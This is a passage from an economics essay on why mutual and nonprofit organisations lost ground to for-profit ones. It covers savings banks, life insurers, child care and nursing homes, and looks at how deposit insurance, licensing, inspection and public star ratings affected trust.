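Now suppose the saver must hand over his money before the bank chooses a project and decides how much capital to hold. The shareholders no longer have a reason to put in their own money, and they prefer the bad project whatever they have promised. They might promise the saver $33 if the investment does well and $15 if it does badly, which the risky project could pay. But if they switch to the bad project and it succeeds, they have $35 after paying the manager, so they can pay the saver $33 and keep $2. If it fails, they declare bankruptcy.

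A saver who understands this will believe the stock bank's offer only if it assumes the bad project. That offer pays $35 if the project succeeds and $1 if it fails, or $18 on average. The mutual can still offer a certain $21.50, so even a saver who did not mind risk would choose the mutual.

The mutual's manager is cautious out of self-interest. He cannot take more than his usual perquisites however well the bank does, and he loses years of them if it fails. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, by contrast, the nonprofit form improves quality only if the founder has some scruples. Rasmusen argues that depositors are better off with "a risk-averse scoundrel" than with an altruist who buys high-risk securities. His argument works for banks because savers and a selfish manager both want the bank to be safe. Self-interest would not similarly lead a nursing home's director to answer a resident's bell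 at night.

It also stops working when a bank is close to failure. A manager who expects to lose his job anyway has little to lose from a gamble that might save it, so Rasmusen expected troubled mutuals to make some exceptionally risky loans.

### How safe the mutuals were

Mutual savings banks rarely failed. In New York only one failed before the Civil War, and none failed in the panics of 1873 and 1893. From 1930 to 1933 about 9,100 commercial banks failed across the country, compared with ten mutual savings banks out of more than 500.

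The national comparison probably overstates how much safer the mutuals were, because most of them were in the Northeast, where commercial banks were also safer than average early on. In Rhode Island, only four of 62 banks failed between 1830 and 1845. State law also helped keep mutuals safe, since New York at first limited its savings banks to government debt and deposits in commercial banks. Maryland had no such rule, yet the Savings Bank of Baltimore kept only about a tenth of its portfolio in railroad bonds and bank and utility shares. This suggests that managers were cautious even where the law let them take risks.

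The record of the S&Ls suggests that the mutual form was not the only reason savings banks were safe. Most S&Ls were also mutuals, but 526 S&Ls failed from 1930 to 1933, and they kept failing at a high rate until the end of the decade, though less often over the whole decade than commercial banks. S&L managers presumably had much the same reasons for caution as savings bank managers, so the difference in failures must come from something else, such as the loans each made.

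Wright takes a more favourable view of stock banks in *Governance and the Success of U.S. Community Banks, 1790-2010*. He finds that, on average, only about 1 per cent of commercial banks failed each year over those 220 years, and he credits local, long-term shareholders who elected careful directors. This corrects the picture of shareholders as gamblers. Still, at a steady 1 per cent a year, a bank had an 18 per cent chance of failing within twenty years, so a worker saving for old age had reason to look for something safer.

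The customers of the early mutuals also fit Rasmusen's model. In the 1830s, unskilled labourers made up 40 to 50 per cent of new depositors at the Bank for Savings in New York, the largest savings bank in the country. Many mutuals discouraged large deposits by capping them or paying a lower interest rate on them, partly because large depositors were the quickest to leave in a crisis. During the panic of 1837, the average withdrawal from the Bank for Savings was $216, while the average account held $133.

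Rasmusen points out that an uninformed depositor is fairly safe if the other depositors are equally uninformed, because nobody knows when to run. In the nursing-home example, informed families helped everyone else because the home had to provide good care to keep them. In an uninsured bank, informed depositors might withdraw their money first and leave the losses to the rest. Better information for some customers can therefore hurt the others, which is one reason to protect depositors directly.

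### Savings move to commercial banks

A time deposit is money left in a bank to earn interest, rather than to pay bills. Rasmusen reports how different institutions shared these deposits between 1880 and 1935:

| Year | Mutual savings banks (%) | S&Ls (%) | Commercial banks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 87.5 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| 1890 | 73.7 | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| 1895 | 69.3 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| 1900 | 69.3 | 12.0 | 18.7 |
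| 1910 | 56.2 | 9.0 | 34.8 |
| 1920 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 49.9 |
| 1925 | 31.5 | 16.3 | 52.2 |
| 1930 | 31.3 | 17.8 | 47.7 |
| 1935 | 40.1 | 16.7 | 42.1 |

The figures come from the economist John Lintner, who filled some gaps by interpolation and extrapolation, so small changes between neighbouring years may mean little.

Federal deposit insurance cannot have caused the fall, because Congress created it only in 1933. If better protection drew savers away from mutuals, it must have come earlier, perhaps from bank supervision. The National Banking Act of 1863 created a class of "national banks" and a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, to inspect them. But commercial banks as a whole still held only 11.7 per cent of time deposits in 1880 and 18.7 per cent in 1900, so if inspection drew savers to them, it did so very slowly.

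Rasmusen puts more weight on reputation. Commercial banks that survived for decades became known as safe and stood to lose that reputation if they gambled. Commercial banks made their largest gains between 1900 and 1920, when few national banks failed. The share of national banks operating at the start of a decade that failed during it fell from 7 per cent in the 1890s to 3 per cent in the next decade and 1 per cent in the 1910s.

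He also notes that commercial banks lost share only in 1890–95 and 1925–35, which both overlapped with waves of failures. The first period is weak evidence, because the loss was less than one percentage point, which could be a product of interpolation, and mutual savings banks lost more than four points in the same years. The second is more persuasive, because mutual savings banks regained almost nine points between 1930 and 1935. Part of that gain may be mechanical, since when thousands of commercial banks close, their deposits drop out of the total even if nobody moves money to a mutual.

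Much of the early decline also had little to do with trust in shareholders. Between 1880 and 1895, the share held by mutual savings banks fell by 18 percentage points, but S&Ls gained 14 of them. Since most S&Ls were mutuals, savings were mainly moving from one kind of mutual to another. If we count all S&Ls as mutuals, the combined share was 88 per cent in 1880 and 84.5 per cent in 1895. The trust explanation has to account for the period from 1895 to 1925, when the combined share fell to 48 per cent.

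The country was also growing in places where savers had no mutual savings bank. As late as 1947 only seventeen states authorised them, and only fifteen of the 531 banks were west of Pennsylvania. As more of the nation's savings came from states with few or none, mutual savings banks' national share would have fallen even if their existing depositors had kept their accounts.

Geography probably accounts for a good part of the fall in mutual savings banks' national share, but some savers in the old mutual states must also have moved their money elsewhere. From 1880 to 1925 that share fell to 36 per cent of its original level. As a rough calculation, suppose the mutuals had kept their share of deposits in every state that chartered them. Those states would then have held at most 36 per cent of the country's time deposits in 1925, even if they had held all of them in 1880. That seems too little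 for a group that included New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania.

Politics decided which institutions American savers could choose from before trust could influence their choice. However much savers in Georgia or Kansas distrusted shareholders, they could not use a mutual savings bank unless the law permitted one and someone started it. *The Institutional Foundations of Personal Finance* (Wadhwani, 2011) describes the American savings system as more fragmented than those of most industrialising countries, and argues that federalism and lobbying by existing firms made it harder to create a central public provider.

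A shortage of founders mattered even where the law favored mutuals. Four-fifths of the mutual savings banks that survived in 1960 dated from before 1875, so the main period of founding ended about twenty years before commercial banks began to take the mutuals' customers. A new mutual cannot sell shares to raise its first capital, so it needs a philanthropist or a founder willing to put up money for a return limited to perquisites. Wadhwani attributes the relative decline of mutuals to more competition for savings deposits, lower barriers to entry and changes in public policy. That explanation fits the dates better than a simple change in whom savers trusted.

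### Insurance after 1933

The Banking Act of 1933 created the FDIC both to insure depositors and to inspect the riskiness of banks' loans. Rasmusen's example can show why the two tasks belong together. If the government guaranteed deposits without inspecting banks, a stock bank could promise the saver $35, choose the bad project, and leave the insurer to pay $34 whenever it failed. The saver would leave the cautious mutual for the riskier bank. But if inspectors make the stock bank hold $12 of capital and keep it away from the bad project, it can again offer a safe $24, and the saver has no reason to choose the mutual, which offers $21.50.

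Rasmusen concluded that mutuals could not have survived in the long run if deposit insurance and limits on interest rates had been the only rules, because their costs were higher and they no longer offered extra safety. But S&Ls, most of them still mutual, gained market share for decades, and at their height mutuals financed about half of the country's single-family mortgages.

Other laws also helped the mutuals. Mutual savings banks and mutual S&Ls paid no federal corporate income tax until 1952, and a generous allowance for bad debts kept their taxes close to zero until 1962. The FDIC dates the end of their last tax preference to 1996. Regulation Q capped the interest that commercial banks could pay on savings, but did not at first apply to S&Ls. When Congress extended the caps in 1966, it let S&Ls pay a quarter of a percentage point more. This gave a saver choosing between two insured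 accounts a reason to pick the S&L, whether or not he trusted it more. Limits on new banks also slowed the arrival of competitors.

Comparing stock and mutual S&Ls is therefore a better test, since both had the advantage on interest rates. Stock S&Ls held 11 per cent of the industry's assets in 1955 and 40 per cent in 1983. As the trust explanation predicts, insured depositors evidently did not insist on a mutual. But most of the increase came after 1975, when stock S&Ls held 21 per cent of the industry's deposits. In 1976 federal regulators ended a twelve-year ban and let federally chartered mutuals convert to stock ownership where state law allowed stock charters. More than 205 had converted by 1983.

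The mutuals most likely to convert were large, had little capital relative to their debts, and operated in competitive, growing markets. According to the FDIC, insolvent mutuals were more likely to convert than solvent ones, because they needed new capital. This need explains why managers wanted shareholders when they did. Deposit insurance probably made conversion easier by giving depositors no reason to leave when shareholders took over.

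This need is greatest after heavy losses. From 1984 to 2015 mutuals earned an average of 0.89 per cent of their assets a year before tax. Suppose a mutual has capital worth 10 per cent of its assets and loses half of that capital. At that rate of profit it would need more than five years to rebuild it, even if it paid no tax and did not grow. A stock bank in the same position could try to sell new shares straight away.

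Around 1980, many mutuals held long-term, fixed-rate loans that they had funded with short-term deposits. The interest rate on three-month Treasury bills rose from 4.34 per cent in 1976 to 14.24 per cent in 1980, while Regulation Q limited the interest mutuals could pay depositors. Savers moved their money to money market funds, which paid more.

Rasmusen found it ironic that these funds were themselves mutuals, although for-profit advisory companies ran them. He explained that their managers have few chances to abuse their position because the funds publish their expenses and mostly buy publicly traded assets, so there are no friendly loans to hide. Savers were willing to move money from insured accounts to an investment run by a for-profit company when the assets were simple and the costs were public.

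Between 1984 and 1994 the number of mutuals fell from more than 2,400 to 1,076, and their share of the banking industry's assets fell from about 16 per cent to just under 4. The FDIC attributes this mainly to the wave of failures and conversions that followed the losses and to the growth of securitisation, in which lenders sell mortgages to investors instead of holding them. Neither cause depends on depositors learning to trust shareholder-owned banks in those years, and deposits had already been insured for half a century.

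The latest official count, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024), found 297 mutual savings banks in mid-2024, down 40 per cent from 495 in 2011, though their total assets had grown by 13.4 per cent to $186 billion. Other banks belong to mutual holding companies, which can sell a minority of a subsidiary's shares to investors while keeping control for depositors. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulatory Modernization and Relief for Mutual Holding Companies* (2026) counted 143 of these among 4,287 insured institutions in March 2026, with 0.9 per cent of all assets.

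The Federal Reserve Board proposes to loosen the rules on raising capital for such companies. The Board notes that mutuals rely heavily on retained earnings and that a new mutual has none, which supports the capital explanation. It adds that mutuals are at a disadvantage against credit unions, which are also member-owned but pay no federal income tax. A loss of trust in member ownership can't easily explain this disadvantage, since it would affect credit unions too.

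Mutuals were still more cautious than stock banks when deposits were insured. From 1987 to 2015 mutuals set aside an average of 0.20 per cent of assets a year for bad loans, nearly half the average at stock-owned community banks. Most of that gap reflects the mutuals' focus on mortgages. Among mortgage specialists, mutuals set aside only slightly less than stock banks. Whatever extra caution remains mainly benefits the insurer. Insured depositors now benefit very little from it, so it gives them little reason to choose a mutual.

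### Life insurance and the cost of starting a company

Someone who buys life insurance also pays now for a promise he cannot check, and his family may not collect for forty years. Here too, mutuals had more than 85 per cent of the insurance in force in 1850, but by 2000 they had about 15 per cent. The usual explanation is that state regulation replaced the protection that mutual ownership had given policyholders.

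Mutuals declined unevenly. Stock companies had 46 per cent of the market by 1870, and the two forms stayed roughly level until the 1910s. Three large insurers, Metropolitan, Equitable and Prudential, then became mutuals and raised the mutual share to 75 per cent. That share began a lasting decline only after 1950, although state regulation had been growing since the middle of the nineteenth century.

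In *Regulation, Capital, and the Evolution of Organizational Form in U.S. Life Insurance*, Zanjani tests the usual explanation, that regulation made mutuals unnecessary, using companies founded between 1900 and 1949. Each state had its own insurance laws, and a company had to obey the laws of every state where it did business. If the explanation were right, founders should have chosen the stock form more often in states that protected policyholders well.

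Mutuals were somewhat more common in states that had adopted the reforms that followed New York's 1905 investigation of life insurers. These reforms covered matters such as investments, expenses and policy terms. The clearest pattern was that new mutuals opened mostly where they needed much less starting capital than stock companies. Some states required $100,000 or more from a stock company but $25,000 or less from a mutual, and 114 of 138 new mutuals, not counting existing insurers that reorganised, opened under rules of this kind. Mutuals made up more than half of the 87 new companies in Iowa and Nebraska, but only two of the 87 in Missouri, Oklahoma and Colorado.

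A statistical model that allowed for other differences gave similar results. The predicted chance that a new company would be a mutual was 30 per cent where a mutual needed no money to start and a stock company needed $100,000, but 7 per cent where both needed $100,000.

The capital requirement for stock companies offers a direct test of the trust explanation. Zanjani found that states with higher requirements for stock companies had more mutuals. The trust explanation predicts the opposite, because stock companies that must hold more capital are safer, so buyers should have less need of mutuals. The finding is what we would expect if founders chose the form that took less capital to start. This particular result is not statistically significant when he compares each state only with itself over time, but that is a demanding test because many states hardly changed their rules.

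He offers several possible reasons for the link between consumer protection and mutuals. The reforms may have made stock companies less profitable, or they may have strengthened policyholders' rights in mutuals. Rules on expenses and investments may also have helped keep managers in check, as shareholders do in stock companies. This resembles Ben-Ner's point that better information could make nonprofits more efficient. Supervision can make up for the weaknesses of both mutuals and stock companies, and which effect is larger depends on what the supervisor checks.

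New York's Deposit Law of 1849 shows how hard it can be to tell whether mutuals declined because buyers came to trust stock companies or because mutuals couldn't raise enough capital. The law required every life insurer to report annually and deposit $100,000, and it restricted their investments. None of the six companies founded in New York in the 1850s was a mutual, compared with eight of the eighteen founded elsewhere. Hansmann took the rise of stock companies after the law as a sign that regulation had made buyers confident in them. Zanjani thinks the deposit may have been more than a new mutual could raise, and cites a historian who wrote that the law "virtually prohibited the formation of any new mutuals". Both explanations fit the numbers, but Zanjani's doesn't depend on a change in what buyers believed.

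His evidence is strongest on why founders stopped creating mutuals. By 1974 the typical state required $600,000 of surplus to start one, and only twelve states still gave mutuals formed in the state easier terms than stock companies. His evidence is weaker on why old mutuals became stock companies late in the century, since they had met the entry requirements long before. Other researchers he cites argue that access to capital was also a main motive for those conversions.

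The Great Depression is the one period when both industries moved back towards mutuals. In the 1930s about a third of new life insurers were mutuals, the highest share since the 1890s, and mutual savings banks were regaining deposits. Frightened customers may have wanted a company without shareholders. Capital was also hard to raise, which would have favoured mutuals because they needed less of it to start. Zanjani leans towards this second explanation for insurance. It works less well for savings banks, because their depositors were mostly choosing among existing banks.

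## Licensing and inspection in child care and nursing homes

Inspectors of child-care centres and nursing homes want to know how staff treat people who may be unable to complain. This is harder to check than a bank's capital, because most of that treatment happens when no inspector is there. Licensing authorities therefore write most of their rules about things they can count.

### What a licence covers

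Hotz and Xiao (2005) point out in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* that American states regulate the inputs to child care, such as how many children each staff member may look after, how much education staff need and how safe the building is, rather than regulating quality directly. The rules vary widely. In 1988 Massachusetts required two carers for every seven infants, while Georgia let one carer look after seven.

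A centre that barely meets the rules gets the same licence as an excellent one. Vlassopoulos considers licensing an imperfect control for this reason and because rules about inputs affect quality only indirectly.

A legal limit on infants per carer should narrow the staffing gap between nonprofits and for-profits only if it is stricter than the ratio for-profits would choose themselves. In an invented example, an unregulated for-profit centre would have seven infants per carer and a nonprofit centre would have five. A limit of eight would change nothing. A limit of six would make the for-profit hire more carers and halve the gap, and a limit of four would bring both centres to the same ratio.

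Inspectors also have to enforce the limit. Suppose the for-profit owner can save $30,000 a year by employing one carer fewer than the law requires. An inspector has a three-in-four chance of noticing on each visit, and the fine is $20,000 each time. With one visit a year, the owner expects to pay $15,000 in fines and still gains by breaking the rule, but three visits raise the expected fines to $45,000, which is more than she saves.

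None of this covers what the carers do with the infants. An owner can meet a staffing rule by hiring cheaper, less able people. Hotz and Xiao give the example that if a state requires teachers to have degrees, centres might employ fewer teachers and more unskilled aides. They also cite theoretical work in which high-quality sellers respond to a legal minimum by improving further, to avoid competing on price with rivals that the minimum has forced to improve. If the high-quality sellers are nonprofits, the quality gap between them and for-profits could persist under a strict minimum.

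The gap between nonprofit and for-profit providers should narrow most on the inputs that inspectors count, in places with strict rules and frequent inspections. How far it narrows on everything else depends on whether better inputs lead to better care.

### Child care in strict and lax states

Child care is a reasonable place to look for this effect because parents are poor judges of its quality. The best-known American evidence comes from the Cost, Quality and Child Outcomes study, which collected data in 1993 from centres in California, Colorado, Connecticut and North Carolina. Neugebauer (1995) reports in *Public and Private Purchasing Practices Drive Quality Down* that parents in the study valued the same things as the experts but rated their own centres well above the trained observers' scores. Their ratings were closest to the observers' on things they could easily see, such as room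 arrangement, and furthest off on things like how teachers dealt with the children. Good centres also charged little more than bad ones.

Education Week (1995) reported that North Carolina had the lowest standards of the four states and the worst centres. The state required less training in early childhood education and allowed more children per staff member.

It was also the only one of the four states where nonprofit centres gave better care than for-profit ones. *Organizational Form, Parental Involvement, and Quality of Care* (Leviten-Reid, 2010) reviews several analyses of the data, which all found that the two kinds of centre gave similar care in the other three states. The trust theory predicts this pattern if strict licensing partly substitutes for nonprofit status.

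Only one of the four states had lax rules, though. If a single state was going to show a gap for some unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be that one. The agreement between analyses adds little evidence because they all used the same centres.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that parents could rely on the nonprofit label to judge aspects of care they couldn't easily observe. One analysis that Leviten-Reid reviews, by Morris and Helburn, looked separately at these aspects, such as the quality of meals and whether teachers talk to children only to correct them. For-profit chains did worse on them, but so did centres run by churches and nonprofit agencies serving poor families. The agencies depended on public subsidies, which Neugebauer says typically paid no more than the market rate, so lack of money may explain their results better than a wish to cheat.

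Parents who paid attention seem to have improved care. Morris and Helburn found that the aspects of care that are hard to observe were better in centres where at least a quarter of parents had come to the last meeting. In Leviten-Reid's study of 183 Canadian centres, having a board controlled by parents predicted better care, though being a parent cooperative did not. Neither result proves that monitoring improves care, because attentive parents may simply choose better centres. But a parent on the board can read the accounts and question the director, which gives her much more information than a licence does.

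Phillips, Howes and Whitebook (1992), in *The Social Policy Context of Child Care*, studied 227 centres in Atlanta, Boston, Detroit, Phoenix and Seattle. In Boston, Detroit and Seattle, where the law allowed at most four infants per adult, observers counted an average of 2.5 to 2.8. In Atlanta, where the law allowed seven, they counted about five. The average centre did better than the law required in every city, so some of the difference may come from what parents in each place expected or could afford rather than from the rules.

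Staff behaviour was less closely related to the strictness of the rules. Teachers in Atlanta were the harshest and least sensitive, as one would expect from the city's lax rules. But teachers in Boston, which had the strictest rules of the five cities, were more detached from the children than teachers in Phoenix, where the rules were nearly as lax as in Atlanta.

Phillips and colleagues tested the effects of state rules and ownership separately, so their results cannot show whether the ownership gap was smaller in Boston than in Atlanta. They found that nonprofit centres were more likely to meet federal standards on staffing, group size and training. The government had adopted these standards in 1980 and dropped them almost immediately, so no centre had to follow them. The true difference may be larger than they measured, because 40 per cent of for-profit centres refused to take part, compared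 with 21 per cent of nonprofits. The directors who refused had reported worse staffing.

*Child care quality in different state policy contexts* (Rigby, Ryan and Brooks-Gunn, 2007) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that licensing narrows the gap between nonprofit and for-profit centres. Using data on 777 children in 14 states, the study found better care in nonprofit centres where states required more teacher training, but no link between state policies and the quality of for-profit centres. If the training rules caused the better care, they widened the gap.

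This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from North Carolina. For-profit centres may have met the training rules and saved money elsewhere, as in Hotz and Xiao's example of teachers and aides. States with strict training rules may also have given nonprofits more money. Either way, it seems unsafe to assume that stricter rules mainly improve for-profits.

In the American and Canadian evidence, nonprofit centres have a modest lead on scales meant to capture quality that no contract can specify. Vlassopoulos thought that government funding could account for at least part of this lead. For-profit centres might also be offering parents other benefits, such as longer hours or a better location, instead of higher quality. A stricter licence would do little about a gap that comes from subsidies, and it could remove an option that some parents had knowingly chosen.

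### Who loses when the minimum rises

*The Child Care Industry*, which uses data from the four-state study, reports that centres receiving public money tied to higher standards had variable costs 19 per cent above those of other centres. If a state raises its licensing standards without funding them, parents and owners have to cover the extra cost.

Comparing strict states with lax ones cannot isolate the effect of the rules, because strict states may also be richer or give child care higher priority. Hotz and Xiao avoid much of this problem by tracking the same local markets in 1987, 1992 and 1997, as states changed their rules. Over that decade, five states began to regulate staffing for infants, and ten began to set education requirements for directors.

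Stricter rules reduced the number of centres, most of all in poorer areas, and the surviving centres did not hire more staff to compensate. Some of the children went to family day care homes, where one person looks after a few children in her own house. Stricter staffing rules for centres raised these homes' income, especially in richer areas, and Hotz and Xiao think at least part of the increase came from taking more children. The homes they studied had no employees, so each carer had more children to watch, and some children could get less attention as a result of a rule meant to increase it. These homes made up 89 per cent of the child-care businesses in the 1997 data, and states often regulate them more lightly than centres.

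When staffing rules became stricter, a larger share of the remaining centres earned accreditation, a voluntary mark of high quality. The effect appeared to be greater in richer areas. Part of the increase could be due to unaccredited centres closing. In 1997 about 94 in every 1,000 centres were accredited. If a new rule closed 100 of the unaccredited ones, the rate would rise from 9.4 to 10.4 per cent even if no centre improved.

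Slightly more than a third of centres were tax-exempt in 1987, and the nonprofit share then fell, as the trust theory would predict. But the number of centres grew by 52 per cent in the same decade, and nonprofits are slow to expand when demand rises quickly, so their share would probably have fallen even if the rules had not changed.

Hansmann gives a higher figure, 56 per cent in 1990, but he counts places for children, while Hotz and Xiao count establishments. He found it odd that nonprofits had more than twice the share in day care that they had in nursing homes, since families presumably watch over their children more closely than over their parents. His explanation is that a small centre spends most of its income on salaries, including the director's. She can raise her own pay when the centre does well, so she gives up little by running it as a nonprofit and may gain tax and regulatory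 benefits. If many small centres are nonprofit for that reason, changes in their number are weak evidence of whom parents trust.

### Nursing homes under inspection

American nursing homes do not follow the simple prediction that nonprofits lose share as regulation erodes their trust advantage. Nonprofits provided 18 per cent of nursing care in 1971 and 23 per cent in 1985, while the industry nearly doubled in size. The increase is more striking because nonprofits usually lose share in fast-growing industries.

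Hansmann takes it as some evidence that a substantial minority of families saw nonprofits as safer. He also suggests that subsidies and favouritism by state licensing authorities may have helped nonprofits. The possibility of favouritism complicates the prediction, because the officials who are supposed to make nonprofit status unnecessary may also decide who can open a home.

His figures stop in 1985, when inspection was weaker than it later became. Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren (2012), in *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, write that better data collection and enforcement have dramatically changed the situation since an account published in 1980. So the period from 1971 to 1985 is probably better evidence of what families do under weak inspection than of what happens once inspection works.

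Minnesota's nursing home market is more closely regulated. Ben-Ner and colleagues studied 367 homes there in 2006: 219 nonprofit, 99 for-profit and 49 run by local governments. The same regulators oversaw all of them. State law also required every home to charge the same price to residents with the same medical condition, so a for-profit home could not offer worse care at a lower price.

Nonprofit homes did at least as well as for-profit homes on every kind of outcome the study measured. The two were mostly equal on outcomes that residents and relatives could observe, and nonprofits did better mainly on those that were harder to observe, especially for relatives. A daughter who visits at weekends can see the size of her father's room, the state of the building and roughly how many nurses are there, but she can't easily tell whether his decline comes from poor care or from his illness.

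Inspectors had not closed this remaining gap, and some problems escape them. Ben-Ner and colleagues cite a check in five large states, where federal inspectors concluded that state inspectors had missed serious deficiencies in 8 to 33 per cent of the inspections they compared. Homes that repeatedly broke the rules did not always face a penalty.

Competition may explain the equality on visible quality as much as inspection does. When every home must charge the same price, families have no reason to accept a worse room, and for-profit homes have to match what their rivals show to visitors. Minnesota also had one set of rules for all homes, so the study provides no evidence on how the gap would change if those rules became stricter. The researchers also used their own judgement to separate visible from less visible outcomes. They list food among the things that a nursing-home visitor can judge,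 while Morris and Helburn list meals among the things that parents of children in day care cannot. This difference may arise because relatives are in nursing homes at lunchtime more often than parents are in day care centers.

Comparisons are also difficult because residents do not end up in homes at random. Nonprofits will look worse than they are if sicker people choose them, and may look better if families who insist on good care choose them. Ben-Ner and colleagues adjusted for residents' health where they could. An earlier study by Chou, from 2002, tried to avoid the problem by using conditions that affect which kinds of home open in an area, such as population density, Medicaid (public health insurance for the poor) payment rates and the number of beds per older person. Ben-Ner and colleagues doubt that these conditions affect only ownership. For instance, homes in an area with many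 beds may compete harder on quality, whoever owns them.

### If the nonprofits leave

The same doubt applies to Grabowski and Hirth's finding that a larger nonprofit share raises quality in for-profit homes. They used growth in demand for nursing care and the nonprofit share of local hospitals to separate cause from effect. Ben-Ner and colleagues object that demand for nursing homes probably depends on their quality, and that hospitals and nursing homes compete for some of the same patients. This objection weakens the finding but does not overturn it, and Ben-Ner and colleagues also cite a later study that found better care in both nonprofit and for-profit homes where nonprofits had a larger share.

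If the finding is right, counting who runs the homes will understate the damage when nonprofits shrink. Suppose nonprofit homes score 80 on some scale of quality and have 30 per cent of residents, while for-profit homes score 70. The average is 73. If the nonprofit share falls to 10 per cent and nothing else changes, the average falls to 71. But if for-profit homes slip to 66 once they face fewer nonprofit rivals, it falls to 67.4. The loss is then 5.6 points instead of 2, and half of it comes from worse care in homes that were for-profit all along. (These numbers are invented.)

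A regulator who raises the minimum and sees the gap narrow may therefore decide too soon that nonprofits are no longer needed. Licensing will keep staffing from falling below the legal minimum, but it will not ensure that nurses stay patient or make up for the loss of homes that chose to exceed that minimum.

How much this matters depends on how nonprofits improve their rivals' care. In Hirth's model, nonprofits attract families who cannot judge quality, so for-profits have to compete for families who can. A licence does not help the first group tell a good home from one that barely passes inspection, but star ratings are meant to.

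### For-profit homes in Germany

German nonprofits started from a much stronger position than American ones, but they have been losing it as new homes have opened. Grant, Kesternich and Van Biesebroeck (2019), in *Entry Decisions and Asymmetric Competition Between Non-Profit and For-Profit Homes*, use official records of every home in the country, which show the number rising from 7,594 in 1999 to 10,200 in 2013. The records cover every second year, and in each one except 2009, for-profits accounted for more of the net increase than nonprofits. By 2013 nonprofits ran 54 per cent of homes, for-profits 41 per cent and public bodies 5 per cent.

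In Germany, any company that meets the rules on buildings and staffing can open a nursing home. Many American states also require the company to show that the area needs one, so founders' choices of legal form should show up in the market sooner in Germany. For-profits have grown by opening new homes, which fits models in which founders choose the legal form.

Inspection did not necessarily cause the change. The staffing and building rules applied to both kinds of home, and Grant and colleagues did not test whether more for-profits opened where inspectors were stricter. Rising demand alone might explain much of the for-profits' entry. The share of Germans over 65 rose from 15 per cent in 1995 to 21 per cent in 2015, and rapid growth in demand usually favours for-profits.

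Funding had also changed, as Germany made long-term care insurance compulsory in 1994. The insurance pays residents a fixed monthly sum that depends on how much care they need, and on average covers about 40 per cent of the price of a nursing home place. This increases demand, but it does not help families judge whether staff will answer a bell at night. The insurance probably mattered less for nursing homes than for care at home, because Germany already had a well-developed system of social assistance for nursing home residents. That assistance still pays the rest of the bill for about a third of them. The records begin in 1999, so they do not cover the market before the insurance was introduced.

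Both for-profit and nonprofit homes were much more reluctant to open near rivals of their own kind than near rivals of the other kind. This also suggests that for-profits were not simply taking over the nonprofits' customers. For-profit homes in particular behaved as if they served a different part of the market, even though the available measures of quality showed no systematic difference between the two kinds.

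Over time, for-profits began to choose locations more as nonprofits did. Grant and colleagues favor the explanation that the newer companies were learning to coexist with competitors without cutting prices. We might also expect this shift if families had come to see the two forms as interchangeable.

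## Public ratings and report cards

A licence shows families that a care home meets a legal minimum, and a rating is supposed to show how far the home exceeds it. Ratings could erode the trust advantage of nonprofits only if several things happened in sequence. Someone has to measure quality and publish the scores, families have to see and use them, and residents have to end up in better homes as a result. For-profit homes that lose residents then have to improve. If all of that happened, a family who had read the scores would learn nothing more about a home's quality from knowing that it was a nonprofit.

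American nursing homes are the best setting for studying how public ratings affect nonprofits' trust advantage, because the federal government has published clinical scores for nearly all of them since 2002 and later changed how it presented the scores.

### What the government measures

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, opened a website called Nursing Home Compare in 1998. *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality* (Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019) reports that the site first listed information such as each home's size, ownership and inspection violations. Families struggled to compare homes because inspectors check roughly 190 requirements. In 2002 CMS launched the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, which added clinical measures such as the share of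 residents with bedsores. CMS published the scores in six states in April and in the rest of the country in November.

By 2008 the site carried 19 clinical measures, and they were hard to interpret. Zhao (2015), in *Competition, Information, and Quality*, points out that a high figure was good for vaccinations but bad for infections. A high rate of pain could mean that staff treated pain badly, or that they took more care to ask about it. In December 2008 CMS added a single rating of one to five stars to these measures.

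The Five-Star rating starts with inspections. The best 10 per cent of homes in each state get five stars, the worst 20 per cent get one, and the rest are divided evenly among two, three and four. CMS then adds or subtracts stars for staffing and clinical measures. A home with three stars for inspections gains one if its staffing rates four or five stars, and another if its clinical measures rate five, so it can finish with five. It loses a star for a one-star rating on staffing or clinical measures.

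Grading inspections on a curve helps families choose between nursing homes, but it hides general progress. If every home in a state halved its violations, the inspection stars would not change, and families could not tell from them that the typical for-profit home had become good enough to trust.

The other weakness is that homes supplied their own figures for staffing and clinical results, and CMS did little or nothing to check them. Cheng (2023), in *Demand for Quality in the Presence of Information Frictions*, reports that the payroll data CMS began to collect in 2016 suggested homes had substantially inflated their earlier staffing figures. Cheng also reports that diagnoses of schizophrenia rose sharply after the government started to publish figures on the inappropriate use of antipsychotic drugs in 2012. Such a diagnosis can make the drugs look appropriate, so a home could improve its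 score without reducing its use of them. Some homes also bring in extra staff around the time they expect an inspection.

Even so, nursing home star ratings are informative. Cornell, Grabowski and colleagues (2019), in *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality?*, used changes over time in how far patients lived from homes with different ratings. Patients who went to a higher-rated home because one was nearer were less likely to die or return to hospital, and they spent fewer days in the home. *Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care* (2026) calls the stars unreliable because they do little to separate good homes from bad ones once the underlying clinical measures are taken into account. A summary can be expected to add little to the figures it summarises, so this criticism is fair for researchers who have those measures but matters less to families who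 will look only at the stars.

The star ratings are a weaker guide to what it is like to live in a home. Kwon and Bowblis (2023), in *How Is the Nursing Home Quality of Care Aligned With the Quality of Life?*, compared them with satisfaction scores at 701 homes in Ohio and found that the two were related, but far from perfectly. Complaints by residents and relatives feed into the inspection stars, but *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* (2023) found that a rating based on complaint investigations alone would differ considerably. The routine inspections seem to outweigh the complaints. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Five-Star Rankings*, ranked 10,676 homes by what consumers said they valued. Only about half of the homes ranked similarly under the star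 ratings.

### Whether families use the scores

The 2002 initiative got plenty of attention. According to CMS's own evaluation of the six pilot states, quoted in Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, visits to the website's nursing home pages rose tenfold and phone enquiries more than doubled.

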